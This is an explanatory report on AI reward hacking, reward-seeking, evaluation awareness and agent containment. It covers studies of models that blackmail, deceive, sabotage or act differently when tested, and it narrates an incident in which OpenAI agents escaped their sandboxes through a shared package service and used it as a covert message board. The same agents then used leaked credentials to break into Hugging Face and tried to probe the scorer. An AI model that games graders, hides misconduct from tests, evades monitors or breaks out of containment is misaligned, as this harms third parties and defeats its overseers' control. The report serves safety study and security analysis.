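Learning one exploit can change a model's behaviour in other situations, including how honest it is. A programmer who fixes a rounding error in invoice software doesn't usually have to worry about that kind of side effect.

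The best-known evidence is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025. The researchers taught models about certain hacks, either in the prompt or through further training on invented documents describing them, then trained the models on coding tasks where those hacks worked. The tasks came from Anthropic's production training. Once the models had learned to hack, the researchers tested them on unrelated matters. According to Rogero, the models had become much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Ordinary safety training with human feedback then removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

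The most successful remedy in the paper is "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still hacks, but because it has permission, training doesn't reward it for disobeying instructions, and the rest of its behaviour suffers less damage. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why this works and that later work has found gaps in it.

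Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, ran a similar experiment at AISI with four open models and programming problems vulnerable to three known hacks. In one version, the prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them. All four models still learned to hack under most training settings.

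The wider misalignment was much less consistent. The highest average across six tests of bad behaviour was 6.4% for models trained with the prompt and 12.8% for those trained only on the invented documents. Most of the 12.8% came from a single test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. Some of the apparent effect may have causes other than hacking. One model's behaviour got worse even when the researchers trained it with the hacks disabled, and in two of the four models the documents made behaviour worse before any reinforcement learning. The experiment supports Anthropic's finding that hacking can spread into other misconduct, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

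*Shallow Beliefs* tested whether training on documents could have the same effect as inoculation prompting. The researchers trained models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, including an article entitled "When We Learned to Love the Hack". This training failed to prevent wider misalignment. Developers therefore can't assume that a model trained on such documents will apply what they say when it hacks.

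### Models that follow the grader

A model can hack from a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering who grades its work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a broader tendency they call reward-seeking, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to whatever it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model may never hack if its grader rewards good work. Its outputs would then look the same as those of a model that does what its developers want.

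To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the model believed. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer the opposite style. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If *f* is the style, *G* the grader and *D* the other party, the measure is

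$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader. The grader's preferences must conflict with users' preferences, because a model that learned only about the grader might reasonably infer that users want the same thing.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* applies this to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader generally grew as training went on. In the most striking test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. An early copy broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late copy, the figures were 87% and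 9%.

A quality inspector who tested the late copy under the second belief would have found that it nearly always did what it had said it would do. The test would have been accurate, but the inspector could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

The method seems to measure something real. When the researchers applied it to an open model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to hack, the average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. But the o3 results come from one model family without safety training, on a particular set of tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Both results may be right, because Olmo's training differs from o3's.

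Researchers are now trying to work out when training has this effect. A trick for skipping tests helps only on tasks that have tests, while guessing what the grader wants can help on almost any task. The toy model in *Physics of RL* therefore suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, even when it starts out rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper also predicts that, for a given amount of computation, varied training favours strategies that work in many environments.

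If that is correct, a common engineering fix may work less well on AI models. When a program passes its tests for the wrong reason, engineers normally add more varied tests. These should remove narrow tricks from an AI model too, but they may also strengthen its general habit of working out what the grader will reward.

### How far patches go

Many engineers would reply that most of these hacks depend on poor graders. A model can't rewrite a test file without permission to edit it, and a database that stores nothing will fail a benchmark that uses random values. The evidence supports much of this. Rogero finds general agreement that tests that are harder to exploit reduce hacking, and several of these experiments included a version with the loopholes closed to train a model that didn't hack.

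The selection example also shows that a patch needn't be perfect. The exploit passes 95% of the time and the honest method 40%, so the honest method will pass more often once a new check catches more than about 58% of exploits. But if a check catches 60% and developers add it only after the tenth round, when nearly every run uses the exploit, the exploit's share would take about 170 more rounds to fall back to 1%. On an impossible task, the honest method can't pass, so any exploit that ever works will still have the advantage. Developers would therefore do well to find broken tasks before they refine their graders.

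Blocking one exploit may also lead a model to try another. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain uses of GitHub during training, its agents tried other commands to get around the block, according to Rogero. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed grader. After training on some of these exploits, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models became more likely to use others that they hadn't trained on. Qwen models did so only when the researchers explicitly asked them to hack. A model may therefore still tend to hack after its developer removes the known exploits.

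| Case | What the test record shows | What a better specification or check can do |
|---|---|---|
| The database stores no data | All tests passed, about six times faster | Solve it, with a storage requirement and random test values |
| The model rewrites the arithmetic test | Test passed | Solve it, by keeping the test file out of reach |
| An agent looks for answers on GitHub | Test passed, if it finds them | Reduce it, though the agent may look elsewhere |
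| The model breaks a promise to finish its task | Task completed | Reduce it, though the model may keep promises only when it expects credit |
| A reward-seeking model behaves well | Test passed, with no misconduct | Little, because there is no bad output to find |

Better training might help in cases where better checks can't. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained models at OpenAI on realistic situations that called for traits such as honesty. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside their training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This encouraging result shows that good behavior can generalize, as bad behavior can. However, a strongly reward-seeking model might also do well on those benchmarks. Repeating Højmark and colleagues' measurement on these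 models would help to determine whether reward-seeking explains the gains.

Only the developer can do most of this work, because the bookkeeper doesn't control the training score. Krentsel and colleagues recommend treating code written by agents as possibly compromised and containing it with ordinary security controls. They also recommend that developers use each failure to correct the requirements, the assumptions or the evaluator, but in their scheme this happens only after someone notices the failure.

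### Shortcuts that people want

Some shortcuts are what the user wants. Rogero cites an analysis by Cursor, which makes a coding agent, of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks from a coding benchmark. An AI auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution rather than working one out. Such retrieval undermines the benchmark as a measure of programming ability. But a company with a broken payment system would be glad if its agent quickly found a published fix, as long as the licence allowed its use.

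The database's trick of keeping the starting number and recalculating the rest would be good engineering if a company really needed to store millions of values from a predictable sequence. Since the same code can be a hack in one company and an improvement in another, nobody can identify reward hacking without knowing what the people who gave the task wanted. Krentsel and colleagues say these intentions have no authoritative written form.

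A ban on unexpected methods would therefore remove much of the benefit of using an agent. Suppose the invoice agent closes twelve of the forty invoices without paying them. This saves the company money and the bookkeeper an afternoon if the twelve were duplicates, but it leaves twelve suppliers without money they are owed if the invoices were genuine. The queue looks the same in both cases, and the bookkeeper can tell which happened only by comparing the closed invoices with the suppliers' statements.

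## Deception, learning in context and the limits of testing

Before trusting the agent with real money, the company could make that comparison by running it on copies of old accounts and counting how often it closes a genuine invoice without paying. Software companies and regulators rely on this kind of testing before release. How much the results show about an agent depends on simple statistics and on whether the agent behaves the same way in a test as it does at work.

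### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose the agent handles 3,000 test invoices, each independent of the others, without one improper closing. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The tester looks for the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.001$$

If an agent completes about 3,000 trials without failing, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.1% of the time. This bound is roughly three divided by the number of clean trials. But a popular agent may take a million actions in a day, and a 0.1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

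The bound also covers only situations like those in the test. Apollo Research gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. In another 20,000 runs the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and the model falsified nothing. Those 20,000 runs put the failure rate below 0.015% for that prompt, but the rate without the explanation was more than ten times that bound.

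Evaluation awareness can prevent test results from predicting how a model behaves in use. If, in the worst case, a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the trials it doesn't recognise provide evidence about its behaviour in use.

| Share of 3,000 clean trials that the model recognises | Trials that still count | Upper bound on the failure rate at work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
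| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | 9.5% |

The tester loses surprisingly little information when a model recognises half of its tests. But the tester rarely knows which row of the table applies, because a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. The table is also accurate only if the unrecognised trials are typical. If the model recognises mainly the tests with a strong temptation to misbehave, the unrecognised trials may be the easy ones.

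### Volkswagen's software and a cheat nobody wrote

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a good test case for technology-neutral law because their software also detected tests. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency described a "switch" that used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to detect an emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to charges including conspiracy to defraud the United States and obstruction of justice, and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

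General law worked well against software that passed its tests by recognising them, without a law specific to such software. Conspiracy and obstruction are general crimes. The ban on "defeat devices" applies only to vehicles and engines, but it covers mechanical valves as well as code.

But Volkswagen's employees had written the switch and then lied about it, so prosecutors could prove what people knew. When a model learns the same behavior in training, there may be no conspirators, and engineers have no line of code to delete. A rule about effects would be easier to apply. American regulations define a defeat device by whether it weakens emission controls in normal driving, and a legislature could similarly forbid selling any product that behaves materially worse in ordinary use than in its safety tests. That rule would apply to any technology, whether or not anyone had planned the difference.

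Somebody would still have to measure the difference between an agent's behavior in tests and in use. Researchers at West Virginia University first found the difference in Volkswagen's emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. A few cars were enough to expose the problem because cars of the same model are much alike. An agent would have to be measured on the work that thousands of customers give it, much of which is confidential.

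### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the best-known experiment on deceptive and coercive behaviour by agents, tested 16 models from several developers as email agents in invented companies. In one scenario, the agent reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and learns from other emails that he is having an affair. Nobody asks the agent to use this information. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the same test, as ice-ice-bear (2026) notes in a blog post on Anthropic's later work.

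In a further version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was being tested. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated it was being evaluated. If the model recognised every test, the measured blackmail rate would be about an eighth of the rate in situations it took to be real.

This comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the model chose which statement to make. In some runs, reading the emails closely might have made it both more suspicious and more careful. A better method is to alter the internal signal directly. When Anthropic suppressed signals linked to testing in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of saying it was being tested fell from about 80% to between 0 and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from zero to between 1% and 9%, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. Recognising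 the test therefore explained part of that model's good behaviour, but it still behaved well most of the time.

Anthropic chose not to publish full figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 on blackmail and two similar scenarios because the model often remarked that it was in a test, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes from the company's report. The perfect scores that began with that model may reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

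### Training against covert actions

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published an attempt to remove the behaviour through training. They defined a covert action as withholding or distorting information that matters to the task, such as hiding a failed step from the user. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about written principles against such actions before acting. They then tested the models in situations outside that training.

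According to Longterm Wiki's summary, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, while its awareness of being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. The researchers therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the principles and how much came from the model noticing tests more often.

If both pairs of figures count runs in comparable tests, the model's stated awareness of being tested can't explain much of the change. Stated awareness rose by only about two runs in every hundred, while covert actions fell by more than twelve. The confound is serious only if the model often recognised a test without saying so. When the researchers removed the parts of the model's written reasoning about being tested, covert behaviour became more common. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, says in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that questions about causality remain.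 He also thinks the awareness comes from training generally, not from a few badly made tasks. One piece of evidence is that Claude Opus 4.5 was about as aware as Sonnet 4.5 after a different training procedure.

### Which training carries over

A company that buys an agent needs it to behave well in situations nobody tested. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of training achieve this. They mostly used older Claude models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data couldn't have included it. They averaged results from three tests, in which an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

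| Further training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an assistant passing up similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the assistant also explains its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that training | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of conversations advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

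The advice conversations did as well as a set of imitation tests 28 times as large, even though the assistant in them talks to a user without using tools. Their quality mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

Training on imitation tests improved the model's scores on the three tests but not on a separate automated audit of other kinds of misconduct, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on imitation tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Volkswagen's cars similarly scored better in tests with little change on the road, but here the researchers were trying to make the model safer.

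In another experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AI systems behaving well, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues don't consider any of this sufficient. They say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to hack rewards in training that encourages it, and that a score of zero applies only to the current tests. Their separate audit is stronger evidence than the original scenarios, but a model might also recognise it as a test.

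### How often current models recognise a test

Spoken awareness has become common since those experiments, although researchers count it in different ways.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) checked whether models mentioned testing while assisting with simulated AI safety research. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure that Anthropic applies to Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators read the model's internal signals, and a judge counts only cases in which awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice.

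| Model | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, before release | Mentions of a possible test, with reasoning switched on | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Awareness in written reasoning, in Apollo's tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, at the same reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, at maximum effort | 50.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal awareness that shaped a choice | 43% |

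Only the three Apollo rows are directly comparable. Based on its figures and the three days it had for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had come close to American ones by June 2026, after showing almost no awareness a few months earlier.

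Models can also tell tests from real use when someone asks them directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of tests and real sessions and asked which kind each one was. Given one record of each kind, the models ranked them correctly between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed developers did best. A model may not use this ability when nobody asks.

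A model's written output is a poor guide to what it has recognised. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activity of six open models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the internal signal hardly predicted which responses would. The test prompts came from well-known benchmarks and may also differ from ordinary chat in style, so the signal may reflect more than awareness. Even so, much of what it reflects would not appear in a log of the model's written reasoning.

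### Which way awareness pushes the results

Recognising a test can make a model look better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs in a test environment. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment.

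*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite at OpenAI. The study compared agents' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use, on long tasks where the agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved its performance substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose for the evaluation made its performance substantially worse.

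The two results may be consistent, because peralice's line mentioned behaviour and so gave the model a good idea of what the test was for. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may continue despite a warning that it would heed in real work. OpenAI has also described models that correctly recognise an alignment test but conclude that the grader rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

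This is worse for a tester than a bias in a known direction. If awareness always halved the failure rate, the tester could correct for it by doubling the measured rate. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives the frequency of awareness but little or nothing on whether it makes behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

Clean results can then become ambiguous. Reviewing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) wrote that far fewer signs of bad behaviour in a later model might increase its concern, because the model could have learned to evade detection. Astra, released in September, did show far fewer signs in some tests. When a safety monitor blocked an action, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs and Astra never did. METR thinks outsiders can't determine through testing before release whether a model has improved or learned to evade detection,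 because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### More realistic tests

Testers can try to make tests harder for models to recognise. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and request patterns of a real coding agent and ran ordinary tasks through their simulation. Models had great difficulty telling the results from the institute's own coding sessions, and the best model was right 62% of the time. The sabotage tests still looked like tests because the tasks were suspicious. In ordinary use, models rarely get the chance to weaken the training of their own successor. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly finds that awareness depends more on whether the task is plausible than on how realistic the scenario looks.

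To test Astra under conditions close to ordinary use, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier agents, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had the new model continue from there with simulated tools. A monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, far below the rates in Apollo's scenarios. Astra still did better than Sol when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed awareness, so awareness expressed in the reasoning doesn't explain the improvement.

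At Astra's rate, a million such tasks would still produce about 630 serious flags. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, the behaviour that matters most to a company like PocketOS. An overall average would have hidden that increase.

Replaying old work tests an agent only on situations that have already happened. OpenAI's employees had presumably not asked the agent to handle a bank failure or a hostile takeover. Testers have to invent such rare, high-stakes situations, and models identify them as possible tests because they are invented.

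### Contrived scenarios and loaded words

Critics say these experiments show less than their headlines suggest. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told a journalist that the blackmail exercise was meant to produce "results that are visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on AI "scheming" with 1970s studies in which researchers claimed to have taught language to apes. They argued that both relied too much on striking anecdotes, lacked proper controls and described behaviour in words that presuppose human motives.

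Some evidence suggests that artificial tests can exaggerate the danger. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the blackmail prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters do in fiction. In a similar test, misbehaviour was much more common when the AI had a name other than Claude. Six OpenAI models also did worse in tests than in real use.

The harm doesn't depend on a motive. If an agent with a real mailbox thinks it is in a thriller and sends the threat, the executive still receives it. An agent can also be wrong that a situation is fictional. In simulated hacking exercises, the UK AI Security Institute saw Astra create false identities to deceive software developers, and the model often considered whether its surroundings were fake. The institute accepts that its evidence would be notably weaker if Astra behaved this way only when it correctly believed its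 surroundings were fake. But it notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting outside their limits.

Neither of the critics' complaints applies to the replayed coding tasks, which contain no drama and can be described without talk of scheming. In one, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. A company can learn more about its likely losses from such cases than from the 96% figure.

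### Changes with no new version

All of these tests rely on the customer using the same agent that was tested. Companies normally ensure this through change control, in which they record each version, review proposed changes and test again before release. In-context learning changes the agent's behaviour without going through any of these steps.

The FDA's predetermined change control plans are the most developed version of this practice for AI. In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, the maker of a program that finds strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new scanner and release the new version only if it matches the old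 one's accuracy on a fixed set of images. A plan can also cover automatic updates or updates for a single hospital.

The arrangement depends on someone being able to test a change before it is used. When an agent changes because of something it reads, there is no time for that test. The invoice agent opens an email, and its next payment may already reflect what the email contained. Nobody proposed the change, and another copy of the agent that opened different emails has changed in a different way. The change may also disappear when the task ends, in which case an engineer who investigates the next morning will find the version that passed the test.

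Researchers have measured large shifts of this kind. Afonin and colleagues (2025) filled prompts with harmful answers on one narrow subject, then asked models about other subjects. With 64 examples, three leading models gave broadly misaligned answers between 2% and 17% of the time, and with 256 examples the rate reached 58%. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng and colleagues found that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. The models' tool choices, which matter more for an agent, shifted along with their stated beliefs.

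These researchers chose material likely to cause a shift, so their figures don't measure how often ordinary email would cause one. Some agents are also quite steady. Arike and colleagues (2025) had agents trade shares in a simulation while other messages pushed them towards a different goal. Every model drifted to some extent, but the best agent kept almost perfectly to its original goal for more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

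A single sentence in the instructions can affect an agent's behaviour as much as a long history. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A harness that shortens a long conversation to save space could drop such a sentence. The agent's failure rate would then rise from 0.4% towards 12% in the middle of a task, with no entry in the change record.

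Engineers could treat the context as part of the software's version. They could keep the most important restrictions outside the text that the harness shortens, review stored memories the same way they review code, and start a fresh session for each batch of invoices. Starting fresh takes little effort and removes most of the drift, but it also discards useful things the agent has learned, such as the fact that one supplier always sends its invoices twice.

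The engineers could also test the agent from the middle of its work. OpenAI's replays already start this way, each with a real conversation and everything the earlier agent had read. The invoice company could save last month's sessions and continue them on a copy of the accounts to see what the agent does next. But to learn how it would respond to a failed payment after three hours of reading email, the engineers would probably have to fake the failure, and a model that has just read that much genuine email may detect that the error message looks wrong.

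## The OpenAI intrusion into Hugging Face and similar laboratory incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents ran into real rather than simulated obstacles. Some of their tasks had no solution, and over about two months the agents found more and more ways around the limits of their sandboxes. In July, several hundred of them broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models.

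People who have studied the incident disagree about whether better containment would have been enough to prevent it. If so, this was a serious but familiar kind of security failure; otherwise, OpenAI also has to change what its training teaches models to do. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

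Most of the evidence is in two accounts published on 26 August, OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and wrote the second account.

### Blocked tasks in May

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, many of which had no direct internet access. Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI gave them an internal copy of Artifactory, a service that fetches and stores software packages. Many sandboxes used the same credential for this service, which could reach the internet.

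On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access and couldn't open the files. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to make Artifactory reach the internet for it. This failed, but the agent left a file there. Four days later, an agent in another run needed a missing protein database. It reasoned that another agent might have a copy and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

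Other agents soon found such notes and added their own, which turned Artifactory into a message board. OpenAI had given them the credential to install packages, so they could do this without breaking into anything. On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly using information from the board. This is a plain case of emergent tool misuse, because the agents found that they could use a tool meant for installing software to write to one another and then to get online.

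Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. The people who later led the company's response didn't know about the board.

### The alert of 27 June

By late June, agents were also using Artifactory during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives the agent a program with a known weakness, which it must exploit to obtain a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off to find the limits of what its models could do.

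On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. The staff who responded traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

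A week later, the agents were using Artifactory so heavily that it crashed. Investigators found an unauthorised user account and signs that someone had taken over the service. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they knew about and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. The people leading the response still didn't know that the board existed. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

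Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service. By that evening they had a new message board.

### The intrusion of 11 to 13 July

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries, handed out assignments, and developed rules for who could change shared files.

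On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose confidential data. By the afternoon, agents were running their own commands on the company's systems. In under 13 hours, they went from one server process to administrator-level access in several clusters of machines. In total, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users and downloaded four private code repositories.

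About 700 agents took part in the attack. Many of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. It didn't yet suspect its own agents. On 19 July, agents in another test gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems, which set off an alert. The two companies then compared their findings and discovered that they were investigating the same stolen credentials. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, 24 days after the earlier alert that hadn't stopped the run.

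### The unsolved tasks

No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Solved tasks made up the remaining 700 of the test and 7% of the tasks discussed. The ratio between the two rates is

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. If OpenAI counted each task once, then at most about 15 of the 700 solved tasks came up at all.

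Hopeless tasks may not be the only reason agents went to the board. An agent that solves its task stops working, so it has less time to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to take part. Both explanations support giving agents an acceptable way to stop when they can't solve a task.

Some of the solved tasks may not have been solved as intended either. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. That would be at least 269 tasks, but only 198 had not been solved by any model, so at least 71 would have been solved some other way. OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was correct, so some earlier successes may have been reward hacks that nobody noticed.

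The agents didn't know how lenient the scorer was. Within hours of setting up the July board, they worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without doing the hacking. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and so expected a second check on how they had obtained the flag. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions, although it also describes the agents' interest in the scorer.

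METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. According to the model, about 60 were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. METR didn't check these labels closely. In either case, the attack was useless because the agents already had the answers that OpenAI's scorer would accept. If they had submitted those answers instead, OpenAI would probably have recorded an impressive score and had no break-in to investigate.

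### The security reading

Much of this is familiar to a security engineer. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another shared a credential and a service they could all write to. That service could reach the internet, so anyone who controlled it could too. A scanner detected the intruders, and the people on duty let them continue. Hugging Face had weaknesses of its own, including working credentials in a public dataset and flaws in the software that processed its users' files.

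OpenAI had also left some of its protections switched off. It already used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many models in training and most internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Its technical report concludes that security fundamentals, including least privilege and isolation, "remain as vital as ever".

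Security engineers use several independent controls so that one unknown flaw isn't enough to get through. This is their standard answer to the objection that OpenAI couldn't have fixed the flaws the agents found in advance, because nobody knew about them. OpenAI adopts this approach and says a group of agents would then have to "simultaneously circumvent the full suite of security controls".

That is true of agents that can't communicate. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past any one control. With a single control, the chance that at least one agent gets out is

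$$1 - 0.9999^{20{,}000} \approx 86\%$$

When agents are isolated and face two independent controls, each must pass both by itself, and the chance that any of them does is about 1 in 5,000. If the first agent to pass the first control can post its method, all the others can start from there, and the chance that at least one passes both rises to about 75%. A message board therefore undermines layered security, and adding more layers only partly makes up for it. On these figures, keeping agents from communicating matters as much as strengthening the outer barrier.

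Real controls differ in strength, and agents that share a method also produce more detectable activity. Still, METR's account resembles the second case. One agent found the credentials, another reproduced the first attack on Hugging Face, a third took control of a server, and hundreds used the results.

The failure of the July repair also does little to undermine the security reading, because a failed patch is weak evidence against real isolation. OpenAI blocked the known flaw but left agents with a shared service that could reach the internet. After 20 July it removed Artifactory from this environment completely and at first denied all outbound network access. If it had done this on 27 June, the agents would have had no obvious way to attack Hugging Face.

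### The agent reading

Other organisations also have careless network settings, but their software does not organise break-ins. People who focus on the agents' behaviour ask why so many of them looked for a way out when they were blocked, and then helped one another use it.

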